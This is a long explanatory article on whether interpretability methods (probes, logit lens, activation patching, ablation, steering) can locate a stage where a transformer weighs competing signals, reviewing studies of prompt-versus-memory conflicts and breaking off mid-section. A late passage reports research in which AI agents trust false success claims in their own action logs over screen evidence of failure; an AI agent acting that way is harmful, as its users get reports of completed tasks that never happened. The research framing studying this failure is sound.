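# Whether interpretability methods can find a stage between input and response where a transformer weighs competing signals

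## What would count as a gap between input and response

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a 2017 design that passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before making a prediction. Interpretability research tries to explain these networks' outputs from the numbers they compute along the way.

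Prompts often give a model grounds for two different answers. For example, a prompt may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the model's training text places it in Paris, or a user may insist on a wrong result for a sum the model can do correctly. The model gives one answer, so something between the prompt and the response settles the conflict. The model may compare the two signals in an internal quantity that then determines the response. Or each signal may separately raise the score of its own answer, and the higher score determines the response at the end. These two arrangements can produce the same outputs. To tell them apart, researchers need a precise definition of "between" in a transformer and a realistic view of what their methods can detect.

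### One pass through the network

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. Layer 30 can still read what layer 5 wrote, unless a layer in between cancels it.

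Each layer contains attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Only attention heads carry information between positions. For the current position, a head scores every position up to and including it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a sort of lookup memory, in which each neuron detects a pattern in the stream and adds more of its own fixed vector the more strongly it fires. Feed-forward blocks also contain a nonlinear step, so they can compute things that no weighted sum can, such as which of two quantities is larger.

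After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary. This produces a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The relevant measure for a choice between two answers is the margin, the difference between their logits.

The final vector is a sum, and the last step multiplies it by a matrix (after a rescaling that analysts usually treat as constant). Ferrando and colleagues can therefore rewrite the logits as a sum of separate contributions, one from each head, one from each feed-forward block and one from the original token. This means two signals can settle a choice without interacting before they are added. If one head adds three points to "Paris" and another adds four to "Rome", the model outputs "Rome".

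### Depth and length

Each pass through the network produces probabilities for the next token. The system picks a token from them, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text until the reply ends. A gap between input and response could therefore lie between the early and late layers of one pass, or it could span several passes. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, hundreds of passes may separate the prompt from the answer, and each token written along the way becomes input for the later passes.

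*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that once a model's written reasoning is complete, a shallow circuit (one whose depth does not grow with the problem) can get the answer from the prompt and that reasoning as well as the model does. This is because the final answer takes only one more pass through a fixed number of layers. Any work that needs many sequential steps must therefore already have happened in the written reasoning.

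So a stage found across a model's layers may have little to do with how the same model decides when it writes out its reasoning first. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests a vision-language model, Gemma-4-26B, on a task with two competing solutions, one that matches objects and one that matches the relation between them. A few attention heads carry nearly all of the causal signal. Zeroing the three strongest heads for the relational solution dropped the model's direct answers to chance. When the same damaged model reasoned in writing, it was back at 100%, so it could solve the task without those heads.

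### Registering, combining, deliberating

People who say that a model "weighs" its options may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims need very different evidence.

The mildest claim of a gap is that the input registers before the answer forms. Supporting it takes only a layer that contains some information about the prompt but not yet the answer. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* gives such evidence for Llama models. The study used pairs of minimally different prompts, replaced activations layer by layer, and counted how often the predicted answer flipped. It found an inflection point, which it calls the onset, after which replacements largely stop changing the answer. This is very weak evidence of weighing, because every deep network has intermediate states, including a three-layer spam filter. In a transformer, the answer can hardly exist in the earliest layers,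 where attention heads have yet to gather the words of the question.

A stronger claim is that one variable combines the competing signals and that the response then depends on it. To support this claim, a researcher has to find the variable, show that both signals change it, and show that changing it changes the response. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) gives an example from a small network, in which attention combines the observed values so that a single "belief coordinate" carries the direction of the evidence about a hidden common cause. That network learned one narrow task, for which a running tally of evidence is the right thing to compute, so the result doesn't show whether large models trained on general text build anything similar when a user contradicts them.

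Deliberation, in the sense used here, also requires that reasons can change the result and that the model can report them. It does not require experience or feeling. Researchers could test for it by altering the considerations to see whether the choice shifts as their content suggests it should, and by comparing the model's account of its reasons with what drove the choice. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a clean version of the second test in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictional agents, each of whom chose between pairs of items, such as condos or refrigerators, by a weighted sum of five attributes. The weights were random and never appeared in the training data. When later asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave figures that correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50.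 Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. After further training on examples of correct reports, they rose to about 0.75 on agents left out of that extra training.

Plunkett and colleagues stay agnostic about whether the models introspect. They estimated the "actual" weights by regression on the models' choices, and a network in which each attribute adds to the logits separately would yield the same estimates as one that first forms a total. So a model might report its weights accurately without applying them together at any internal stage. Conversely, a system can combine signals without having any reasons to report, as a thermostat does when it combines a set temperature and a measured one into a single variable.

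### What each tool can show

A linear probe is the easiest instrument to use. The researcher collects activations from one layer over many prompts, labels each prompt (for example, by whether the user is right or wrong) and trains a simple classifier to recover the label. The usual score is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. If the label is which side of a conflict ends up winning, a successful probe has found an outcome signal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a result supports only a limited conclusion. If a probe predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may hold some other property that affects both the activations and the refusal.

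The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the later layers. This shows the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. An answer that appears is already output-ready, but a missing answer is less informative, because the layer may hold it in a form that later layers still have to convert. In some models the lens gives implausible readings, and Ferrando and colleagues describe trained corrections for this.

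Activation patching is the first of the tools that intervenes in the model's computation. In the Primer's illustration, a model completes "Paris is in" with France and "Rome is in" with Italy. Copying the output of one feed-forward block from the Paris run into the Rome run flips the prediction from Italy to France. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a component's effect as the model's output with the replacement minus its output without it. A researcher can patch a whole vector, one head's output, or the residual stream's coordinate along a single direction.

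A patch can produce the expected output without changing the part of the state that normally determines it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example, following an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A state has three coordinates, and the rest of the network outputs the sum of the second and third. The first coordinate differs between inputs but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on these inputs, so the third normally determines it. Run A has the state (2, 0, 1) and outputs 1, while run B has the state (0, 0, 0) and outputs 0. Patching B with A's value along the direction that mixes the first two coordinates equally changes B's state to (1, 1, 0). B's output rises to 1, matching A's, although its third coordinate is still 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal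 Claims* (2026) lists the absence of dormant routes, like the one through the second coordinate, among the common assumptions behind patching studies.

Ablation means removing a component and measuring how much of an effect is lost. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, varied how often each of two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how the counts shifted the margin between two answers in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Removing sets of between one and twelve heads eliminated 65.5 to 91.6% of the effect, so the heads clearly matter. A null result is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for the missing one, or the network may compute the same thing twice and still work when either copy is removed. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on a task where the model must pick the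 right one of two names, and found features that respond very selectively to particular names. Ablating a feature lowered the margin by 0.7, against a typical margin of 3.73, so the features do affect the answer, but with fifteen of them ablated at once the model still got 98% of prompts right. Setting a component's output to zero can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and the damage may come from that.

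In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations and check whether its behaviour shifts. A large enough addition in any direction will disrupt the model, so its size must be chosen carefully. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) set its steering vectors to 3% of the average size of the residual stream at each layer, scaled by factors from 0.5 to 2. Steering changed how often the model declined to answer, which could have been because the model's confidence had changed or because its rule for turning confidence into abstention had. The study separated these explanations with a mediation analysis, a step many studies omit. The direction found by a highly accurate probe may still work poorly for steering.

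### Two networks that behave alike

An artificial example shows what these tools would find if a weighing stage existed. In it, a is the strength of the pull towards "Rome", which comes from the prompt, and b is the strength of the pull towards "Paris", which comes from training. Layer 5 holds a and b separately. Layer 10 reads both and writes a new quantity, m = 2a − 3b. Later layers read only m, and the network answers Rome if m is positive and Paris if it is negative. With a = 4 and b = 2, m is 2 and the answer is Rome. If b rises to 3, m becomes −1 and the answer is Paris. This "combining network" has a weighing stage at layer 10.

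A linear probe trained at layer 5 to predict the answer will be right every time, five layers before the network compares anything. Layer 5 contains a and b, and the probe can learn the weights 2 and −3, so it does the subtraction itself.

In the additive network, layer 5 is the same, but no layer writes m. A head in layer 11 reads a and adds 2a to the logit for Rome, and a head in layer 12 reads b and adds 3b to the logit for Paris. The margin between the answers is 2a − 3b, so both networks give the same answer on every prompt, and no behavioural experiment on the choices can distinguish them. The probe cannot distinguish them either, because it is perfect in both, and neither can the logit lens at layer 10, because it shows no answer in either.

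Patching in its most obvious form does no better. In the additive network with a = 4 and b = 2, a researcher can patch layer 5 along the probe's direction with the value from the run where b = 3. This moves the state along that direction until the probe's reading equals the donor's −1. The state is then roughly a = 3.54 and b = 2.69. The later heads compute a margin of −1 from these values without using any combined variable m, and the answer flips to Paris. The researcher seems to have changed the choice by changing m, but the network never forms m. The patch works because moving along the probe's direction changes a and b in proportion to their effects on the output.

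Two experiments distinguish the combining network from the additive one. The first changes one pull at a time. In the combining network, the single component that writes m changes its output when either pull changes, whereas each head in the additive network responds to only one pull. The second experiment overwrites the raw pulls, a and b, at layer 11. The additive network's answer follows the new values, but the combining network's answer doesn't change, because m is already written and the network no longer needs the raw pulls after layer 10.

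Once both heads of the additive network have written to the residual stream, it contains 2a − 3b along the direction that separates Rome from Paris in the output matrix. That quantity depends on both pulls and completely determines the choice. Although this is weighing in the arithmetic sense, every transformer that chooses between two answers has such a total by construction, so finding one reveals nothing about how a particular model handles conflict. The interesting claim is that the pulls combine earlier, in some form other than the final score.

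### Five tests for a weighing stage

The two networks suggest what to demand of a real model. A candidate stage should pass all five of these:

1. Both signals are readable separately. A probe for one works while the other varies freely, which requires prompts that vary them independently.
2. The answer is not yet output-ready. The logit lens finds no settled preference at the stage.
3. One variable depends on both signals. Changing either signal alone moves it, and some component of the network writes it. A sum that exists only in the researcher's probe does not count.
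4. Changing the variable changes the choice. The text stays coherent, and random changes of equal size have no such effect.
5. Changes to the inputs act through the variable. Hold it at its old value while the prompt changes, and the choice should stay where it was. Overwrite the raw signals in later layers, and the choice should still stay.

The additive network passes more of these checks than one would like. It passes the first two. Because of the probe's direction, it can also pass the fourth, and it passes the first half of the fifth. It fails only the two most laborious checks, which test what writes the variable and what happens when someone overwrites the raw signals.

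The fourth test requires coherent text because a hard enough push makes a model's output incoherent, and a garbled reply that no longer mentions Rome does not count as a decision for Paris. Random pushes of equal size guard against the same mistake. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) shows how to run much of the fourth and fifth tests on a real model. It pairs prompts that differ in how authoritative a source appears, measures each prompt's coordinate along an "authority" direction, and gives the low-authority prompt its partner's coordinate while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Then it makes the reverse swap. The study measures how much of the original gap in behaviour these swaps close, and compares that with the same swaps along random directions and along directions matched to the natural variation of the activations. The authority coordinate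 represents one of the pulls, but to test for a weighing stage, the swap would have to work on a variable that both pulls move.

Results on real models are a matter of degree. A variable may carry 40% of an input's effect while the rest travels by other paths, and a real stage may survive an ablation that should have destroyed it, because the model has redundancy. A failed test is therefore evidence against a stage but does not always rule it out.

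### Present in the activations, absent from the answer

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) describes a case where information could be read from a network that did not use it at all. Darade and Thorat trained small ten-layer transformers from scratch to report the digit at position D when a number N is written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The textbook method computes B^D, divides N by it, rounds down, and takes the remainder after division by B. Three networks, trained from different random starts, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

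Probes suggested that the networks use the textbook method. At the position of the token for D, a linear readout recovered B^D perfectly at layer 0 and explained 96% of the variation in N/B^D at layer 2. The answer became readable late, at the output positions. Predicting the same quantities directly from N, B and D explained only 25% of the variation in B^D and 50% in the quotient, so the networks had clearly made them more accessible. But some of the quantities were nearly as readable in untrained networks with random weights, which was already a reason for caution.

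Darade and Thorat then blocked the output positions from attending to the D position, a few layers at a time. Blocking layers 4 to 9 barely reduced accuracy, which stayed at 99.75%. Accuracy fell to 91% when they extended the block down to layer 2, and to 35% when they extended it to layer 1. The output was relying on what it read from D in the early layers, although the quotient remained highly readable in later ones.

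To find out what that early reading carried, they replaced the information the output received from the D position with information from a donor prompt that differed from the original in just one of the three inputs. If the output were reading the quotient N/B^D there, a donor with a different N should change the answer. Instead, the networks gave the original answer 100% of the time. Changing B had no effect either. With a donor that differed only in D, the networks gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output therefore used only D from that position, even though probes could decode the quotient there.

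A wider search for the routes that matter kept about a fifth of the possible attention links, and the reduced network still reached 93.4% accuracy. In that network, N, B and D travel to the output positions along mostly separate paths and combine late. This is closer to the additive network than to the combining one, but it is not conclusive, because Darade and Thorat did not analyze the computation at the output positions and leave open that the three inputs combine there in some structured, nonlinear way. The networks are also tiny and have a single skill, so only the method carries over to language models, in particular the use of donors that differ in one input at a time, which could be used to apply the third test above.

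A milder separation appears in ordinary dialogue. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a model represents its conversation partner's expertise, which no prompt states outright and the model has to infer over several turns. It uses synthetic research-planning dialogues between model-played characters at four levels of expertise. Probes read the partner's expertise best in the early layers and fell to near chance by the middle of the network. Patching gave almost the opposite pattern. Injecting the difference between an expert and a novice partner at the layer where probes read it best barely changed a fixed readout in a late layer. When the difference was injected past the midpoint, almost all of it reached that readout, an effect more than ten times as large.

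According to the study, the network represents expertise well before that information becomes causally active. If so, a researcher who looks for a weighing stage where the probes are strongest will look too early. But part of the late effect may arise because layers add to the residual stream, so a vector injected shortly before a readout has few layers left to disturb it, whatever it represents. A random control matched for content put the transition at the same layer, which fits this explanation at least as well as the study's. The study covers one model and measures influence by the late-layer readout, which may not track what the model would go on to write.

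## A stored fact against a contradicting prompt

When a prompt contains a false statement, the model can repeat it or answer from what it learned in training. This was the first conflict that interpretability researchers studied closely, partly because each answer is usually one word, so they can follow two logits through the network and see which is higher at the end. The early studies, from 2023 and 2024, used small models. They matter now mostly for their methods and for a claim about "factual" attention heads that later experiments overturned.

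### One head in Pythia

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that state a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing some 250 countries with each other's capitals. They then counted how often a model gave the prompt's answer (London) and how often it gave the stored answer (Warsaw).

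Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appears in the Pythia models' training text, which is public. The models gave a country's real capital more often when the country was more common in that text. A false capital also had less effect if it was common in the text, like Beijing, than if it was rare, like Palikir. Larger models gave the stored answer more often, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The competing signals therefore vary in strength, but this is true of both the combining network and the additive one.

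The study then looked for the attention heads responsible. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, it identified a "memory head", the seventh in layer 15, that favours the stored answer. Multiplying the vectors this head copies by −0.7 raised the share of answers that matched the prompt from 26% to 86% (the abstract gives 88%) and lowered the share that matched the stored fact from 43% to 4%.

That is a large effect for one head, but it is hard to interpret. The multiplier is negative, so it reverses the head's support for the stored answer rather than just removing it. Turning the head up had a much smaller effect, raising stored answers only to 50%. Turning the head down also changed how the replies began. Before the change, 7,961 replies opened with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those went on to give the prompt's answer. Once a reply has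 started to repeat the prompt's sentence, London is the obvious way to finish it. So the head may have affected the opening words, with the choice of city following from them several tokens later. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down makes the model copy more from the prompt.

They also found that many of the words the head's weights promote are geographical, such as "Italy", "Brazil" and "Athens", and concluded that the head carries geographical information rather than a general sense of truth. When they applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, both kinds of answer became rarer and more replies contained neither.

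### How much a head adds to the margin

The calculation that picked out the memory head relies on the final logits being a sum. Let h be the vector that a head writes to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. Multiplying h by a token's column in the output matrix, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products gives the head's contribution to that token's logit. Its contribution to the margin between two answers, say "Google" and "Apple", is the difference:

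contribution = (h · column for Google) − (h · column for Apple)

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates and the head wrote h = (1, −2). Let the column for Google be (−0.2, 0.5) and the column for Apple (0.3, 0.1). The head then adds −0.2 − 1.0 = −1.2 to Google's logit and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to Apple's, which changes Google's margin over Apple by −1.3. If the rest of the network gives Google 15.0 and Apple 14.2, the head turns Google's 0.8 lead into a 0.5 lead for Apple. Nearly all of this change comes from lowering Google's logit.

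The calculation covers only what a head writes directly into the final sum. If a later layer uses the head's output, the calculation attributes the resulting effect to that layer. The method also splits the margin into separate contributions in any transformer, including one with a weighing stage, so a list of heads for and against an answer isn't evidence that the network is additive.

### The contest in GPT-2

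The best-known study of this conflict is *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Its prompts state a false fact and then repeat the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The study tested GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 such prompts each, drawn from CounterFact. GPT-2 gave the true answer in only 4% of cases and Pythia in 30%; otherwise they gave the false one.

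At the last position of the prompt in GPT-2, the logit lens shows the logits of both answers starting below 1 and climbing to around 15 in the final layer. The false answer's logit becomes clearly higher after the fifth layer, and the gap keeps growing. Attention contributes more to this gap than the feed-forward blocks do. Several heads, mostly in layers 7, 9 and 10, push strongly towards the false answer. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 push strongly towards the true answer, supplying about 70% of all the contributions in the network that favour it.

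These two heads attend mainly to the word "Google", as the heads on the other side do, but they lower its logit rather than retrieve "Apple" from the network's stored facts about iPhones. Their contributions to the false answer's logit were −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads in the network. They did not raise the true answer's logit more than other heads in their layers did. Like the head in the worked example, they help the true answer by lowering the false one's logit.

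Ortu and colleagues tested this by removing both heads, which cut GPT-2's true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by five, true answers rose to about 50%. (If the example head's output came entirely from the word "Google", this change would turn its −1.3 into −6.5.) Boosting three similar heads in Pythia also raised true answers to about 50%.

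These networks may seem to contain a few late heads that detect a false statement and suppress it. Such heads would be good candidates for where the network compares the prompt with a stored fact, because detecting that "Google" is false requires that comparison.

### What the replications found

Two teams from the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed most of the original findings in both models. The competition appears late in the network, attention matters more than the feed-forward blocks, and a few heads dominate by attending to the false word. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, added a control that the original lacked by boosting random heads in the same layers of GPT-2. The model mostly kept repeating the false answer for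 multipliers up to ten, so the effect does depend on which heads one boosts.

According to the original study, its dataset contains only prompts that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent. But Dotsinski and colleagues found that this was true of 9,137 of Pythia's 10,000 prompts and only 5,179 of GPT-2's. For almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, then, the true answer was not the model's top prediction even without the false statement, so it's unclear how much the stored fact conflicted with the prompt. The main findings held after they filtered the prompts again.

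The claim about where the network stores the two answers was less well supported. Ortu and colleagues had reported that in GPT-2's early layers, the true answer is most visible at the position of the subject ("iPhone") and the false one at the position of the false word. Dotsinski and colleagues got the same result in GPT-2 but found that product names could explain it. Over half of the prompts concern vehicles and computers, and many of those products carry their maker's name, like the Honda Aviator or Microsoft Office 2007. The lens was finding "Honda" at a position where the prompt already contained "Honda". In prompts about arts and entertainment, which seldom include the true answer, neither answer was strongly visible at the subject. Neither the original results nor the new ones supported the claim for Pythia.

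Campregher and colleagues measured how much this leak matters. In 62% of the prompts used for GPT-2, the subject contains the true answer. With the two heads' attention boosted tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of those prompts but in only 23% of the rest. In the rest, 45% of its replies were neither the true answer nor the false one given in the prompt. Much of what looked like recall was therefore GPT-2 copying the true answer from the subject. Pythia relied on the leak less, but the boost also had less effect on it, raising true answers from about 30% to about 40% on prompts that did not contain the answer.

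Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated half-sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). Without any intervention, GPT-2's true answers rose from 5% to 50%, about the level that boosting the heads had reached on the original prompts. So a good part of the false answers came from GPT-2 finishing the repeated half-sentence the same way twice.

They also tried the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Only one head stood out, and it favoured the false answer. Switching it off or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer had only a mild effect, raising true answers from 15% to 22%. The study leaves open the possibilities that larger models spread this work over more heads and that the logit lens misses the heads that matter.

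### Suppressing copies, true or false

Campregher and colleagues then tested whether the heads suppress only statements that contradict the network's stored facts or suppress copying in general. They replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one, so that the prompt first states that Apple developed the iPhone and the model then has to complete the same sentence. If the heads suppress only what the network has stored as false, boosting them should have little effect. If they suppress copying in general, boosting them should make the model worse at repeating the true statement.

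Multiplying the attention by five lowered GPT-2's rate of true answers to below 90%, and multiplying it by ten lowered the rate to below 70%. Pythia also fell below 70% at ten, and most of its wrong continuations were "the" or "also". These results fit an earlier finding by Callum McDougall and colleagues that the layer-10 head in GPT-2 reduces repetition in many kinds of text.

This undermines the idea that the heads arbitrate between truth and falsehood, because they lower the logit of a word that has already appeared in the prompt whether or not the statement is true. In the original experiment, the researchers always made that word false, so a head that suppresses every repeated word would look the same as one that detects falsehoods.

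True statements held up better, which a defender of the arbiter reading could cite as evidence, but a simple sum also predicts this. The fivefold boost raised GPT-2's true answers to about half when the prompt was false, and removed a much smaller share of them when the prompt was true. The suppressing heads have to outweigh both memory and copying when the prompt is true, because both favour "Apple", but they have to outweigh only copying when the prompt is false, and memory then adds to their effect.

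A head's effect can also depend on the topic. One head in Pythia, the fifth in layer 24, favours the prompt's answer when the answer is a place and the stored answer when it is a language. Its average contribution over the whole dataset is close to zero (0.03), so a search based on averages would miss it. It is hard to see why a general mechanism for weighing the two answers would favour one for places and the other for languages.

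By the five tests, this conflict looks much more like the additive network than the combining one. Heads on both sides read the same word and push its logit in opposite directions. The logit lens can detect the lead that opens after GPT-2's fifth layer, so the lead is already output-ready and fails the second test. It may be only the running total that every transformer has. None of these experiments found an earlier variable that both memory and prompt affect, but they did not rule one out, especially in Llama, where the method found little.

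### A knob for context or memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found something closer to an intermediate variable by changing the task. Their prompts contain a false passage, a question and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely only on it. They fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, then tested it on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. For about 95% of pairs, the model gave both the stored answer when told to ignore the passage and the passage's answer when told to rely on it.

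To find where the instruction takes effect, Minder and colleagues ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied attention outputs at the last position from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. They also examined the intermediate states by having the model output the word that an activation represents. After a patch in favour of the passage, the passage's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. So the choice of source seems to enter the residual stream first, and the answer follows several layers later. Other patches changed one of the answers but not the instruction. The layers involved were partly different for the two answers, but both needed layer 24. Minder and colleagues suspect that this layer loads one answer or the other depending on the instruction.

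They then looked for a single direction, u, in the residual stream after layer 16 that carries the choice. Each training step took a pair of prompts with opposite instructions and replaced one state's coordinate along u with the other's:

new state = old state + (other coordinate − old coordinate) × u

For example, if the old coordinate is 5 and the other is −4, the state moves by −9 along u and everything at right angles to u stays the same. Training kept the network's weights frozen and adjusted only u, to make the altered run produce the answer that the other instruction calls for.

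The main test removed the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate, a single number in one layer, to 6 for answers from the passage and −6 for answers from memory. The fine-tuned model answered 83% of pairs correctly, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction.

The direction also worked in models on which Minder and colleagues had not trained it. With steering and no examples in the prompt, the instruction-following Llama before fine-tuning scored 73%, well above its score with the written instruction. The base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 0% without examples. With ten examples, it did better under steering than under written instructions, and better than the steered fine-tuned model. The direction had little effect in a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because fine-tuning had moved that version's weights furthest from those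 of the model where they found the direction. They found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across the Llama versions, the more the coordinate along the direction differed between the two instructions, the better the model did at the task, with a correlation of 0.908.

This coordinate is a better candidate for an intermediate stage than anything in the GPT-2 work. It sits halfway through the network, before the passage's answer becomes readable, and changing it changes the choice. However, the task specifies which source to use, so the instruction has already settled the conflict by the time the coordinate takes its value. The network only has to pass the result on to later layers. In this task, then, the coordinate is not a stage where the network weighs the sources, although a network could use the same coordinate to choose a source when no instruction specifies one.

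The third test would show whether it does. It needs prompts that contain no instruction and that vary how strongly memory and the prompt each favour their answer. The frequency effects in Pythia suggest a way to do this. One could replace a rare false capital with a common one, or an obscure country with a famous one, and check whether the coordinate shifts towards memory. If it does, holding the coordinate fixed should remove the effect of frequency on the answer. If the answer still varies with frequency, then memory and prompt are competing through some other mechanism, and the knob merely overrides them.

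The learned direction u could also work through a dormant route, like the second coordinate in the three-coordinate example, because training searches for any u that produces the desired answer. The 0.908 correlation does not rule this out, because the inert coordinate in that example also differed between the two runs. The earlier patches of whole attention outputs don't depend on a learned direction, so they are firmer evidence that the choice of source enters around layers 12 to 16.

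Minder and colleagues also report that steering and fine-tuning both work better when the model can copy the answer from the passage. When the passage only changes one step of a calculation, for instance by redefining part of a sum, the models are worse at carrying that change through to the answer.

### A tempting answer in the middle layers

People asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before settling on Springfield. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked for a similar shift from a wrong answer to the right one across the layers of 18 language models, from GPT-2 to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Some of their questions have a tempting wrong answer, such as naming a state's largest city as its capital or classifying a whale as a fish. In others, the wrong answer is not especially tempting, such as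 Marseille for the capital of France.

At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. Suppose the right answer's lead at four successive layers is −0.5, −2, −0.3 and 1.5. If the right answer wins in the end, as it does here, their "change of mind" measure is the wrong answer's largest lead, which is 2. If the last value were −1.2 instead, the measure would be the partial recovery from −2 to −1.2, which is 0.8. A second measure, "time to decision", is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, here the fourth.

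Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting answer. On the capitals, OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized open model, favoured the largest city in its middle layers and the real capital in later ones. In all layers, GPT-2 favoured the tempting city and the largest Llama favoured the real capital. Mid-sized models generally showed the largest shifts between answers. Adding measures of this kind to the models' final outputs also improved predictions of human accuracy and response times. This suggests that similar features make a question hard for people and for models, but it doesn't show that both process the question in the same way.

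Hu and colleagues read the layers without intervening in them. An additive network could produce the same pattern if a head in layer 11 raised the score for Chicago and a stronger head in layer 20 raised the score for Springfield. The lens would show Chicago leading and then Springfield, but no component would have compared the two or revised anything.

Most of these questions also pit one stored association against another, with nothing false in the prompt. Two other sets come closest to a contradicting prompt. One describes a carpenter as somebody's grandmother and tests whether the model completes the next sentence with "woman" or "man". The other has the model judge whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion clashes with common belief. In both, information in the prompt competes with what the model learned in training. When there was a conflict, the right answer took more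 layers to settle in these two sets, but the change-of-mind measure was not reliably higher, unlike in the other sets.

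## Two sources in the prompt that disagree

When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, researchers can rewrite the prompt but cannot easily weaken the memory. If both signals come from the prompt, neither has the advantage of being memorised, and researchers can add or remove either one by changing a few words. This makes it easier to apply the third test, whether one variable responds to both signals.

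### A log that reports success and a screen that shows failure

AI agents, which operate software step by step, usually keep a log of what they have done. The log can be wrong. For example, a tap on a phone screen may miss its button while the log records that Wi-Fi is now on. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested which source determines the agent's next action when the log and the screen disagree. The paper studied decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options in a single pass. These models write no reasoning, so any weighing has to happen within that pass.

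The study used 1,235 moments at which a step should complete a task or part of one. They came from real phone sessions (with each screen given as text), a text game of household chores called ALFWorld, and a simulated online shop called WebShop. Each moment has five versions, which differ only in the log and the observation:

| Version | Log lists the action | Log claims success | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
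| Done | yes | no | the step worked |
| Done, with claim | yes | yes | the step worked |
| Honest | no | no | the step is not done |
| Logged | yes | no | the step had no effect |
| Logged, with claim | yes | yes | the step had no effect |

For each version, the study recorded the log-probability of the option that assumes success, such as "complete" or "buy now". Subtraction then isolates each source:

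observation effect = Done − Logged

logged-action effect = Logged − Honest

claim effect = Logged with claim − Logged

An effect of +0.7 roughly doubles the option's probability. In decider-4b, an open model with 4 billion parameters, a phone screen that showed the finished step added only 0.05. Listing the tap in the log added 1.10, which triples the probability, and a false claim of success added another 0.80.

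Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested four models, including a closed commercial one, in all three settings. In all 12 combinations, either the logged action or the claim had a larger average effect than the observation. When a step had failed and the claim was false, the models still went ahead in 53 to 100% of cases. Training a language model into a decision model does not seem to cause this, because Qwen3.5-4B already responded far more to the claim (+0.51) than to the screen (+0.02) before that training.

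The models' activations nevertheless contained information about the failure. On phones, when every step was logged as a success, decider-4b's output separated failed steps from successful ones only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.51), while a linear probe on its middle layers reached 0.74. Probes were perfect in ALFWorld and WebShop, but so was a simple classifier trained on the input text, because failures there produce fixed text such as "Nothing happens."

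### When each source reaches the decision position

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues traced the two sources through decider-4b by patching the decision position, the token position where the network's choice is read off. They patched one layer at a time between versions of the prompt that differ in one source, and measured how much of that source's effect each patch restored. This shows how much of the source's influence has reached the decision position by that layer. The rest is still at other positions, and later attention layers can copy it from there.

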